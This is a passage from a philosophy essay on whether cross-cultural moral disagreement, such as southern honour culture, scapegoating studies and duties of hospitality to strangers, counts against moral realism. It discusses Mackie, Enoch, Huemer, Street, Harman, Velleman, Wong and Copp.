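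By the time of the research, the South had police and very little herding. White men there were still much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings arising from arguments, but not in killings during robberies and other serious crimes. White southerners were also more likely than northerners to say in surveys that violence was "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man".

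In one of their experiments, Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers as a hardworking 27-year-old looking for a job. In some letters, he said he had been convicted of manslaughter after killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. In other letters, he admitted stealing a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but the two groups responded alike to the thief.

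The other experiment used white male students at the University of Michigan. As each one walked down a narrow corridor, a man working with the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Saliva samples showed large rises in cortisol, a stress hormone, and testosterone among southerners, and much smaller changes among northerners.

Doris and Stich then ask whether the difference would disappear under ideal conditions like Brandt's. Southerners do not seem to be making an exception for themselves, since they would presumably let any insulted man fight. Both sides would agree that the student had been insulted. There is no evidence that southerners reason badly about violence. Doris and Stich tentatively conclude that the difference might well persist.

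The experiments are weaker evidence for this than the surveys. A student can be furious and still think it wrong to hit anyone, so we can't infer his moral views from his hormones. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) reports a similar objection by Brian Leiter and by Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, that southerners may just be readier to forgive violence, or may differ from northerners only in degree. One southern employer replied that the killing was "an unfortunate incident" that could have happened to anyone, which fits this objection because it excuses the killing without approving of it.

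The surveys do ask about justification, but Doris and Stich overlook the important factual question of what happens to a man who walks away from an insult. If southerners expect him to face worse bullying and northerners expect the matter to end there, the two groups may value safety equally, and each may be right about its own region. Researchers could test this by asking both groups about an insult that will have no consequences if the victim ignores it. The remark that a man who walks away is "not much of a man" suggests that many southerners would still think less of him.

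A rival theory of honour would make the disagreement deeper. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) presents honour as a system of rules for contests over prestige, and rejects the idea that it is mainly a way to deter attackers. On that theory, people would still have a reason to fight even if policing improved.

### Framing an innocent man

A hypothetical story lets researchers fix the facts in advance. Doris and his colleagues gave Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent a story about a town with a history of ethnic violence. Someone has committed a murder, and the townspeople will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish somebody at once. The authorities don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the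 townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

The researchers also asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and the two groups gave similar answers. The study improves on Brandt's method because everyone judged the same act and the researchers checked some of the relevant beliefs. But they did not check, for example, whether students expected the truth to come out, which would give them an extra reason to oppose the plan. The data were also unpublished, and undergraduates are a poor guide to opinion in two large countries.

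Fitzpatrick points out that the groups had a lot in common. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students showed they thought something bad had happened to the innocent man. Both groups seem to value individual liberty and a peaceful community, but to differ over how much of one to give up for the other. Fitzpatrick thinks a disagreement about how to apply shared values is arguably less of a problem for realists. But "apply" is misleading if it suggests that better information would help. Two people who rank peace and liberty differently could agree on every fact about the town and still disagree about the innocent man.

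### Translation and the limits of disagreement

Some philosophers think that very deep moral disagreement is impossible in principle, so that no fieldwork could discover it. Donald Davidson's argument for this begins with translation:

1. A translator can work out what people mean only by assuming that they are right about most things, as she sees them.
2. If her translation has them saying that trees have gills and swim upstream, she should conclude that their word doesn't mean "tree".
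3. The same is true of moral words. If people apply a word mainly to acts she considers vile, it probably doesn't mean "good".
4. So if she can translate a people's moral talk at all, they must agree with her about most moral matters.

The third step is the doubtful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism compares moral words with "amusing". A translator can recognise another people's word for "amusing" by their laughter, so she would not be surprised to learn that they laugh at different things. Moral words might be similar. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) recounts R. M. Hare's story of a missionary who lands among cannibals. Both he and the cannibals use "good" as a general word of praise, but they praise different people and acts. If the missionary can translate the word by noticing that the cannibals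 use it to praise, he doesn't need to agree with them much about what deserves praise. Davidson, however, held that his argument covered evaluations as well as descriptions.

Even if Davidson was right, his argument leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whom a duty covers. Suppose a translator hears a word that people use when they talk about feeding their children, repaying loans and sitting with a sick neighbour. She translates it as "duty", then finds that they never use it about strangers. She has no reason to change her translation, since nearly everything they call a duty is something she would call a duty too. Because most of daily life takes place among people who know each other, two societies can agree about almost every case that comes up even if people in one of them recognise no duties to most of humanity.

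Philippa Foot argued that moral concepts, like the concept of rudeness, can't be applied to just anything. Someone who says that it is rude to walk slowly up to a door, but can't explain how this could offend anybody, has not understood the word. Similarly, she thought that clasping and unclasping one's hands could not become a virtue just because someone approved of it, since a virtue must have some connection with human good and harm.

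One reply is that these concepts are either too broad or too narrow to rule out serious disagreement. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of something good, nearly everyone values it, but a warrior and a pacifist will consider very different people courageous. If it means facing death in battle, they will agree about who has it, but the pacifist may not admire those people for it. Foot later accepted part of this criticism.

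Foot's limits restrict what a duty can be about much more than whom it protects. A rule against wounding people is plainly about human harm, even if it protects only the members of one village. The word "innocent" works in the same way. According to Wong's 1998 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of relativism cite the widespread ban on killing the innocent, and Michael Walzer replies that societies differ about who counts as innocent. People who regard every member of an enemy clan as guilty of its last murder can accept the ban and still kill a child of that clan. Foot could say that they are misusing the word, because the child has done nothing. But they may answer that guilt belongs to families, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "innocent" alone could prove them wrong.

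### False beliefs about outsiders

Some violence depends almost entirely on a factual mistake. The families in Brown's example would have had no reason to harm a suspected sorcerer if they had not believed he was a murderer.

Fear of another people can work similarly, but it isn't always mistaken. When two villages raid each other, each is right to expect another raid, so ending their hostility requires different circumstances rather than better information. Cashdan found much more hostility to outsiders in societies with frequent wars, which fits this explanation, although hostility could also cause the wars.

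Ideally, researchers would test how much hostility depends on error by correcting people's beliefs about a group and then measuring the hostility that remained. Ross and Pisor's study of two Colombian communities is a rough substitute. If Ross and Pisor are right that inland Afrocolombians took more from their Emberá neighbours because they underestimated how poor those neighbours were, correcting the mistake should stop the extra taking. But coastal Afrocolombians, who did not make this mistake, still favoured their own group when they gave money away, so accurate beliefs about need did not make them impartial.

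Players in the experiment with invented teams had few false beliefs about their opponents, but they still favoured their teammates. These games suggest that people can prefer insiders without being mistaken about outsiders, and that active ill will depends more on fear, rivalry and beliefs about who deserves what.

Not all moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts. The Hurons who burned a captive they called nephew may have had religious beliefs that made his death seem necessary, but they knew he could suffer. Insulting beliefs about outsiders can also result from hostility. People who call their neighbours "louse eggs" do not mean it literally, so correcting them would not make them any friendlier.

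Differences in values can be hard to separate from differences in circumstances, as in Yasawa, Fiji. A 2016 article by Rita Anne McNamara, Ara Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich, quoted in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, reports that Yasawans are generally hospitable to everyone. But they often see wrongs against more distant outsiders as more permissible, and find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people in their village. The resorts have dismissed many villagers for theft soon after hiring them.

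The villagers may think that the rule against stealing protects outsiders less. Or they may be following a local tradition, also mentioned in the article, of redistributing goods according to need, since a luxury hotel has more than it needs. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask whether it is worse to steal from a rich villager or a poor stranger. People who care only about need would object more to stealing from the stranger.

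## Does moral variety count against moral realism?

Some moral disagreements would probably remain even if everyone got the facts right. But people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, so moral variety needs further argument to count as evidence against moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks a thing good while another thinks it bad, which doesn't follow. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and people now reject it, which shows only that there has never been a universally accepted truth about slavery; the Greeks may simply have been wrong.

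### Mackie's argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie, the error theorist, made a better argument in 1977. He knew that disagreement alone proves nothing, because scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they have to speculate from inadequate evidence, while people accept different moral codes because they live differently. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout quotes his claim that "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not the other way round.

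Philosophers usually read this as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Moral codes vary a great deal, both between societies and within them.
2. Perhaps the codes reflect different ways of life. Or perhaps everyone perceives the same objective values, but most people perceive them very badly.
3. Ways of life explain the variation better than bad perception does.
4. So moral codes probably reflect ways of life and not objective values.

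Moral facts could exist even if Mackie's account of where moral beliefs come from is right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. At most, his account removes one reason to believe in moral facts, namely that we need them to explain why people think as they do.

This is little comfort to realists, though, because if moral beliefs don't reflect the moral facts, nobody knows what the facts are. Enoch, himself a realist, thinks realists should avoid this position if they can.

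### How much error should a realist expect?

The third step of Mackie's argument depends on how often a realist expects people to make moral mistakes. Some invented figures will show how much it depends on this.

Let R be realism, W the hypothesis that moral codes only reflect ways of life, and E the evidence. *P*(R | E) means the probability of R given E. Then:

*P*(R | E) / *P*(W | E) = [*P*(E | R) / *P*(E | W)] × [*P*(R) / *P*(W)]

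In words, evidence favours whichever hypothesis gave us more reason to expect it, but how probable the hypotheses were beforehand matters too.

Suppose researchers ask ten unrelated societies whether a household must shelter strangers, and the societies split six to four or five to five. If codes reflect ways of life, and about half of all ways of life favour such a duty, each society is as likely to accept it as to reject it. The chance of so even a split is then about 66%. A realist thinks that the question has a correct answer and that each society has some chance, *p*, of finding it. The chance that exactly *k* of the ten societies find it is

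C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* societies from ten. Adding the results for *k* = 4, 5 and 6 gives the chance of an even split. The last column of the table assumes that R and W were equally probable to begin with and are the only possibilities.

| Each society's chance of finding the correct answer | Chance of so even a split if realism is true | How many times likelier the split is on Mackie's hypothesis | Probability of realism after the split |
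| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.3% | 51 | 2% |
| 75% | 22% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 56% | 1.2 | 46% |

Moral variety is a serious problem for realists who think moral truths are obvious to nearly everyone, but realists who expect many mistakes have almost nothing to explain. Expecting mistakes, however, gives them less reason to trust their own society's moral beliefs. If societies get this question right only 60% of the time, their own society's belief in the duty is hardly better evidence for it than a coin toss.

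The realist could more sensibly say that some moral questions are harder than others. The survey of 60 societies found no sign of a society that thinks helping relatives is bad, so she can claim that most societies get that question right and that far fewer are right about what people owe outsiders. She then has to explain why questions about outsiders are so hard.

The calculation also ignores which societies are on which side. If the societies that accept the duty are mostly those where travel is dangerous, that fits Mackie's hypothesis better than the idea that societies make mistakes at random. The realist can reply that both kinds of society may be right, because only one has inns. This reply doesn't work when a way of life changes what people want to believe without changing what is right, as when people who own slaves approve of slavery.

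### Bias, ignorance and disputes in other fields

Enoch thinks that self-interest explains much moral error. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger believe that people should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, nearly everyone else is mistaken, but understandably so, since admitting the mistake would mean giving up most of what they own or thinking of themselves as terrible. Accepting a theorem seldom has such consequences for mathematicians, which may be why they disagree less. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if people's moral views went against their interests, for example if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it acceptable.

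Self-interest would also help explain why outsiders are a hard case. People can gain by taking outsiders' cattle or keeping their doors shut to them, and outsiders are seldom present when a community argues about its rules. In the experiment Smith and Kurzban described, each player preferred the division that gave them more, which also fits this explanation. But Hopi adults had nothing obvious to gain from letting children play roughly with birds, and the Urapmin adopted a morality that condemned much of their ordinary life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, it is hard to establish empirically that self-interest is the source of a moral disagreement.

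It is also hard to tell whose belief self-interest has distorted. Hill people who travel benefit from a duty of hospitality, just as innkeepers on the coast benefit from the lack of one. If self-interest discredits the coast people's belief, it discredits the hill people's too. A constructivist can also accept everything Enoch says about interests and add that interests shape people's conventions, and therefore their duties. Enoch grants this, since he only wants to show that realists can explain disagreement, not that they alone can.

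Ignorance of the facts explains some moral disagreement, but Enoch doubts that it explains all. He finds it unbelievable that a Nazi would have accepted human rights after learning about the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. Realists therefore also appeal to other failings, such as a lack of imagination. David Brink stresses that most people have not reflected systematically on their moral beliefs. Derek Parfit hoped for more agreement in future, because people have pursued non-religious moral reasoning for only a short time.

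These are fair points, but they make the realist's reply difficult to test. Moral philosophers have presumably reflected more systematically than most people, and they still disagree about what makes an act right. They also disagree about what counts as a failing in moral judgement. Many think emotion distorts it, but others think emotion can help people see what matters.

People also disagree in fields where hardly anyone doubts that there are truths. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, cites an ancient Egyptian belief that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and an Iroquois one that the continents formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back. Geologists don't conclude from such beliefs that there is no fact about how continents form. An anti-realist will answer that geologists at least agree about what evidence would settle a dispute. Enoch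 replies that people have methods for moral disputes too, such as drawing analogies, pointing out contradictions and imagining themselves on the other side. These methods don't persuade everyone, but neither do the methods of science, which some creationists reject.

Enoch also imagines two careful, sober people who do the same long calculation and get different results. We would think that at least one of them had made a mistake, even if we couldn't find it, and nobody would conclude that the calculation has no correct answer. He argues that a realist may think the same about two sensible people who disagree about drug laws. This is consistent, but it helps only those who are already realists. Also, people who check each other's arithmetic nearly always end up agreeing, which is good evidence that calculations have one correct answer, but they often still disagree after checking each other's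 moral reasoning.

Finally, philosophers disagree about moral realism as persistently as people disagree about abortion. If lasting disagreement among sensible people showed that a question has no true answer, there would be no true answer to whether realism is false, and the argument would defeat itself. Mackie's version is less vulnerable to this problem than most because it relies on the cause of moral disagreement, not just its existence. He explains moral disagreement by differences in how people live, and it would be odd to explain philosophers' disagreement about realism the same way.

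### Other arguments from disagreement

Enoch distinguishes ten arguments from disagreement and suspects that some people find it plausible that disagreement counts against moral realism because they confuse these arguments with one another. A popular one starts from the thought that it is arrogant for Westerners to call other peoples' values mistaken. This thought probably explains some of the appeal of Herskovits's 1947 statement. But a duty not to be arrogant is at most a reason to keep quiet or speak politely, not evidence that nobody is mistaken.

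Other arguments against moral realism rely very little on disagreement. Gilbert Harman argues that what a person ought to do depends on what that person has some motive to do. Since motives differ, few duties could then bind everyone, but a realist has no reason to accept the claim about motives. Realists must also explain how anyone could come to know moral facts that have no causal effects. This problem, which Enoch considers the most serious challenge to his own kind of realism, would be just as serious if everyone agreed about morality.

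Enoch concludes that disagreement by itself has almost no weight against realism. I think this goes slightly too far, and some of his own concessions support a more moderate conclusion. He allows that Mackie's argument can carry some weight with undecided people, and that its force depends on what other reasons they have for or against realism. Disagreement is also strong evidence against the kind of realism that holds that moral truths are obvious to anyone who understands them.

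### Does growing agreement support realism?

Huemer argues that growing moral agreement counts in favour of realism. He says societies all over the world have been converging on liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Every country has now made slavery illegal, most of them in the past two hundred years. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote. In Europe, the yearly murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3.

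Huemer considers several rival explanations. He says genes can't have changed fast enough, since racial segregation was law in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and proposing it fifty years later would have ended a politician's career. Culture can change that quickly, but saying that it did only restates what needs explaining. If each reform had a separate explanation, such as slavery not suiting industrial economies, it would be a coincidence that all the reforms express the same moral outlook. Liberal values don't look like an inherited prejudice either, since they oppose people's tendency to favour their own group. Huemer concludes that people have slowly overcome their biases and recognised that liberal values are correct, much as astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela have come to agree about the age of the Earth.

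Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Better policing could reduce murder without changing anyone's values. Countries also copied their laws from one another or had them imposed by colonial rulers, so the worldwide ban on slavery represents far fewer independent discoveries than there are countries. Democracy has lost ground in several countries since Huemer wrote that it was "poised to take over the globe".

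Cofnas (2020) argues in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that many people favour liberal values out of self-interest, which could explain all the reforms together. This would remove Huemer's coincidence, since slaves, women and colonised peoples all gain when nobody counts as inferior. Cofnas adds that prosperous societies suppress violence more effectively and make it easier for people to empathise with others. He thinks evolution gave people empathy for reasons unconnected with moral truth, so beliefs based on empathy are no evidence for realism.

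Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because slaves presumably always wanted to be free, and many people who opposed slavery had nothing to gain from abolition. Empathy may explain their opposition. But a realist can say that empathy is how they noticed that the suffering of slaves mattered. Whether convergence supports realism then depends on whether empathy can reveal moral truths, and the history of abolition won't settle that question.

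Constructivists can also explain convergence. If values depend on ways of life, they should become more alike as ways of life do. Over the past two centuries, much of the world has moved to cities, taken up paid work and begun to trade with strangers. The study of 15 populations gives this explanation a little support, since communities that bought more of their food made fairer offers to anonymous partners. So both realists and constructivists could have expected some convergence. Such convergence counts mainly against the view that moral values drift at random, which neither side holds.

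### Street's dilemma

Cofnas's point about empathy is a case of a more general problem for realists, which the philosopher Sharon Street set out in 2006. People tend to think that they have a greater obligation to help their own children than to help strangers. Ancestors with this tendency probably left more descendants, so natural selection may well have shaped the judgement, and many others like it. Street asks how this influence is related to moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and argues that neither possible answer helps the realist:

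- If there is no relation, selection pushed people's moral judgements in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the judgements turned out to be true, so nobody should trust them.
- If there is a relation, it is presumably that selection favoured people who could detect moral facts. But biologists can explain why parents favour their children without mentioning moral facts. It is enough that the children of such parents were more likely to survive.

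Street's own conclusion is that values depend on our attitudes, which is a form of metaethical constructivism.

The biological part of the argument is less secure than it may seem. Cofnas gives the example of the incest taboo, which Westermarck explained by an evolved sexual aversion between people who grow up together. The aversion only puts people off sex with their own childhood companions, while the taboo forbids sex between any siblings. So even if natural selection produced the aversion, something else must have turned it into a moral rule. Cofnas thinks that Street overstated how well evolution explains moral judgements, and that such explanations show at best how a judgement could have arisen.

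Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept Street's argument for most everyday moral beliefs but make an exception for universal benevolence, the principle that we have a reason to promote everyone's good impartially. They argue that natural selection can't explain this belief. If they are right, the dilemma threatens common beliefs about duties to family much more than the rarer belief that strangers matter equally. Cofnas replies that we can also imagine a natural explanation for universal benevolence, and that the explanations of the other beliefs are no better.

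The dilemma may also apply to values that people learn from one another. If cultural transmission has nothing to do with moral truth, the realist faces the same coincidence as before. She must also have been lucky enough to be born into the right culture, since moral beliefs differ between cultures.

The realist has a better chance of linking moral truth to culture than to natural selection. A gene spreads only by being passed to descendants, but people can adopt a belief because they have found good reasons for it. Children learn arithmetic at school, but anyone can check it. The realist therefore has to show that people can check moral beliefs too. The hill villagers do something like this when they compare the family's conduct with earlier cases and complain of inconsistency. But finding that two judgements are inconsistent doesn't show which one to give up.

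Cofnas argues that coalitions of the majority in early human groups deliberately imposed rules that promoted the common good. He accepts that knowledge of moral truths could have guided them, but thinks it probably didn't. If people already wanted the results the rules would bring, those wants explain the rules, and moral facts add nothing to the explanation.

### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

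Naturalist realists reply that moral facts are ordinary facts about the world, so it isn't mysterious that people who knew them did better. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, for example, argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. People who grasped these facts could deal more successfully with their neighbours, so selection and learning could have favoured true moral beliefs, much as they favoured true beliefs about where to find water. Sterelny and Fraser claim to vindicate morality only in part, because they think moral thinking also developed for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

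This view fits the evidence of shared values well. All societies depend on cooperation, so they approve of many of the same things. But the practices that sustain cooperation vary with circumstances, such as whether travellers can find an inn.

This view is still a form of realism, because a whole society can be wrong about what sustains cooperation. A village may believe that killing suspected sorcerers protects it, when the killings turn families against each other. The view is also clearer than constructivism about whether the old man in the hills was right to keep insisting that the family owed the traveller a bed. His belief became false only if the road and the inn had made the duty unnecessary, whatever his neighbours thought.

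The treatment of outsiders is a harder case. Torturing captives in front of the whole village may have helped the Iroquois to cooperate with one another. The torture might have been right if moral facts are about cooperation within a group, but it was probably wrong if they are about cooperation among all human beings. A naturalist who takes the second view has to explain why humanity as a whole is the group that counts, when people have mostly depended on much smaller groups.

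It is also unclear why facts about cooperation should give everyone a reason to act. Sharing meat keeps a camp together, but a man who doesn't care about the camp could accept this and still keep the meat for himself.

Another objection concerns what moral words mean. Richard Boyd, also a naturalist, held that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates people's use of the word, even if they often apply it wrongly. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied by imagining a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "right" to guide their conduct just as we do, but whose use of the word is regulated by a different property. On Boyd's account, they and we would be talking about different things. Yet if they called an act right and we called it wrong, we would surely be disagreeing. The same problem could arise with real societies. Suppose one people's use of their word for "duty" is regulated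 by what helps travellers and hosts cooperate, and another's by what strengthens the tribe. Boyd might have to say that the two peoples don't really disagree about their duties to strangers.

### Do ordinary people think that morality is objective?

Realists sometimes claim that common sense supports them, because people who argue about abortion seem to think there is a correct answer. Mackie agreed that people ordinarily assume there are objective moral values, but he thought there were none, so he concluded that ordinary moral judgements were mistaken.

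Psychologists and philosophers have tested this claim. They usually describe two people who disagree about a moral statement and ask participants whether at most one of them can be correct. Anyone who says yes counts as an objectivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people give objectivist answers and a significant number don't. The same person may be an objectivist about robbery but not about abortion. People are more likely to be objectivists about an issue if they feel strongly about it or think most people agree on it. People who believe in a punishing God also tend to give more objectivist answers, as do people who are competing rather than cooperating.

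In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues reported that people were more likely to say that only one side of a moral disagreement could be correct when they thought both sides came from the same culture than when the two came from very different cultures. Some apparent objectivists may therefore be assuming that the two sides share a moral framework. Such a person might say that two hill households who disagree about the traveller can't both be right, but that a hill household and a coast household can.

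She wouldn't have to be a relativist to say this. She may be thinking of the inns, and so believe in a single duty that requires different things in different places. Or she may take "correct" to mean "reasonable, given how they grew up". Researchers can specify the circumstances in a story, but people may still make their own assumptions about a distant culture. Someone who denies that exactly one side is correct might think that neither is, as an error theorist would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sarkissian and colleagues with asking specifically about relativism and using more varied participants than many studies do.

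Their result is compatible with that of the seven-society study, in which most participants still condemned wrongs committed far away, because the two studies measured different judgments. A person can condemn a distant thief by her own standards and also think that people who approve of him are correct by theirs.

These studies can show whether realists are entitled to claim the support of common sense, but not whether realism is true. A widely held belief can be false, as it was when most people believed that the Sun went round the Earth. If many people don't treat morality as objective, realists have less support from common sense than they have supposed. Mackie's error theory is also weaker in that case, because people who never thought that their moral judgements were objective have not made the mistake he accused them of.

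## If values are constructed, are they true only for a culture?

Suppose that when the traveller knocks, the coast family knows that the inns are full and that she may not survive the night. They keep the door shut anyway. Their neighbours don't blame them, but the hill people are appalled when they hear of it. The two communities now agree about the facts but disagree about whether the family had a duty to let her in.

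Even if people make moral values, there may be more to say about the family than that it did wrong by hill standards and nothing wrong by coast standards. That depends on how people make values. A duty might come from an agreement, from what a society needs or from what any reasoning person is committed to, and philosophers who favour different sources reach different verdicts on the family. Some think the traveller has a claim even on people whose culture recognises none.

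### Harman on tacit agreement

Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of a 1975 article, argues that morality arises when a group reaches a tacit agreement about how to deal with one another. People agree, in Harman's sense, if each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. On this view, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another, just as a dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general. Harman thinks it makes no sense to ask whether an act is wrong apart from any agreement.

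He claims this only for what he calls inner judgements, such as "she ought to have opened the door" or "it was wrong of her not to". He treats "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

This means roughly that *D* is the act that person *A* has the best reasons to do, given *A*'s motives *M* and the considerations *C*. In a moral judgement, *M* is the intention to keep to the agreement, so the judgement can't apply to someone who has no such intention. Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to honour the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is now to kill a bank manager. Harman says it would be a misuse of language to call it wrong of this man to kill the manager. We can still call him a criminal and say that such killings are terrible, because neither claim implies that he has any reason to stop.

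Harman (1978) adds in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that a moral demand also applies to people who fail to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect. So if a little more thought would have changed the coast family's minds, they ought to have let the traveller in. If not, the hill people can call what happened terrible and the coast a heartless place, but they can't say it was wrong of the family to turn the traveller away. A hill household that did the same would have done wrong, because it accepts an agreement that covers strangers. The traveller doesn't have to be a party to that agreement, since people can agree among themselves on how to treat others.

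Harman's main evidence is that most people think avoiding harm to others matters more than helping them. For example, they think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five with his organs. Everyone gains if nobody harms anyone. But under a strong duty to help, the rich and powerful would give most of the help and get little in return, so they would agree only to a weaker one. This explanation fits the two communities well. In the hills, anyone can be caught far from home on a winter night, so even the richest household gains from a strong duty to help, whereas people on the coast seldom need to shelter with a stranger.

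It is harder to explain why the hill people take in a pedlar who has no house of his own and can never return the favour. Harman answers that people also want their attitudes to be coherent. Nobody has made an agreement with animals, but it seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty to people and not to animals. He thinks this desire for coherence has also helped to change attitudes to foreigners. But he says habit and self-interest work against it, which is why concern for animals remains weak. Outsiders who have nothing to bargain with therefore depend on how much the group's members care about consistency.

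Anthropologists could cast doubt on this theory by finding powerful people who firmly accept strong duties to help those who can do nothing for them. Bedouin hospitality comes close, but a Bedouin host may need shelter himself one day and has a reputation to protect. In *Realism, not relativism*, a thesis about Harman, Rawlings appeals to universals that anthropologists have found. These universals are weaker evidence against the theory, because people everywhere face similar problems and might reach similar agreements separately. Most participants in the seven-society study condemned wrongs that happened far away, but they were rating how good or bad the acts were, which Harman's theory allows anyone to do.

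### Velleman on kinds of action

Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, thinks the two communities may not be answering the same question. One reason is that a community supplies most of the kinds of action its members can perform. Russians distinguish an outright lie from *vranyo*, a tall story that the teller expects others to hear with a straight face but not quite to believe. Velleman retells an account of a Soviet visitor to England who gave his host detailed news of an émigré's son. The host was a close friend of the family and knew every word was untrue, but he didn't let on.

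Similarly, the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo found nothing quite like a promise among the Ilongot. When friends failed to turn up for work they had arranged with her, they didn't apologise or make excuses, but talked about gifts that might calm her anger. Velleman would say that if we condemn *vranyo* as lying, or the Ilongot for breaking promises, we are judging acts by alternatives these people may not have.

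People in the hills may have a name for the offence of turning away a guest, while people on the coast, where a guest is someone you have invited, would say only that the family had not taken somebody in. But Kauppinen (2015), in a review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, points out that Russians can still mislead people for their own advantage, and that a moral principle can forbid this whatever the local words for it are. Similarly, people in both communities can understand what it is to leave the traveller outside on a night that may kill her. Their different vocabularies might stop them from arguing with each other about the etiquette of hospitality, but they could still argue about whether it was wrong to leave her there.

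Velleman's other argument is that a fact counts in favour of an act only from the perspective of some community's way of life. He compares reasons to rocks, which have weight only where there is gravity. "She will freeze" may be a complete reason for a hill household to open the door, but not for a coast household.

People are driven to make sense to those they live with. To understand one another quickly, they have to assume that others mostly want and fear the same things they do, and this assumption works only if it is mostly true. So the members of a community converge on shared ways of thinking, feeling and acting.

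Velleman argues that people can't converge on just anything, because all human beings dislike pain and separation, for example. He also argues that when people coordinate without a plan, they tend to settle on arrangements that benefit all of them. He borrows Hume's example of two people in a boat with an oar each. If one slacks, the boat goes round in circles, so they soon find a level of effort that gets them across without wearing either of them out. Velleman therefore expects every community to have a recognisably moral way of life, though sometimes an appalling one. Following Sharon Street, he adds that a norm can hold within every community without being universally valid, because there need not be any standard above them all.

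The rowing example helps to explain why people in the same boat treat each other well, but it gives them no reason to pick up a swimmer. On Velleman's view, a hill critic has to look for reasons in the coast people's own way of life, not in hers, and she may not find any. But if they always throw a rope to a stranger who falls into the harbour, for instance, she can ask how the traveller at the door is different.

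It would count against Velleman's view if a people adopted values that their old way of life gave them no reason to adopt. The Urapmin's conversion to Christianity comes close to such a case, but Velleman could say that the humiliation they already felt under colonial rule gave them a reason of their own.

### Wong on several true moralities

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) restates a view he has defended since the 1980s. He compares traditions that put relationships and community first with traditions that put personal autonomy and rights first, and argues that the best explanation of their most difficult moral disagreements includes the claim that there is no single true morality.

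Wong doesn't think every morality is true, however. In his view, human cultures developed moralities to promote and regulate cooperation and to give each person a reasonably coherent set of motives. He concludes that a "bounded plurality" of moralities serve both purposes. In his 2006 book *Natural Moralities*, for example, he argued that any adequate morality needs a norm of reciprocity, because people are too self-interested to cooperate for long without one.

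Wong speaks of "true or most justified" moralities in case moral judgements are more like orders than statements. An order can't be true or false, but it can be more or less sensible.

If the hill code and the coast code are both adequate, a hill woman can be right to say that the family did wrong, and a coast woman can be right to deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this appraiser relativism, because the standards of the person making the judgement apply. Under agent relativism, the standards of the person being judged apply. Harman combines the two, since he thinks inner judgements assume an agreement that the speaker and the agent both accept. Wong rejects Harman's assumption that people have duties only if they have motives to fulfil them, so he can let the hill woman judge the family by hill standards.

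Whether the coast code is adequate depends on whose cooperation counts, and realists who think moral facts are about cooperation face the same question. Leaving a stranger to freeze does little harm to cooperation among coast people, but the code looks much worse if cooperation with everyone who passes through the harbour matters too.

Fieldwork could show that Wong's limits on what counts as an adequate morality are too strict, for example by describing a community that has cooperated well for generations without a norm of reciprocity. It could also weaken his starting point, that traditions seem to differ deeply over community and autonomy, by showing that people within each tradition disagree about these values just as deeply. That disagreement would still need explaining, but it would not be between two moralities.

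### Copp on what a society needs

In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), David Copp argues that a moral judgement is true if it follows from the code that the society has most reason to adopt, given its needs. This may be quite different from the code its members actually follow. Copp says a society's needs include maintaining its population, cooperation among its members and peaceful relations with its neighbours.

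So the neighbours' approval doesn't show that the family acted rightly. The coastal people depend on their harbour, and if travellers die on their doorsteps, fewer will come and the hill people may turn hostile. A duty to take travellers in when the inns are full would be a small burden, because the inns are rarely full. The coastal society therefore probably has most reason to adopt this duty, and the family probably did wrong, although nobody there knows it. Since whole societies can be mistaken in this way, Copp considers himself a moral realist.

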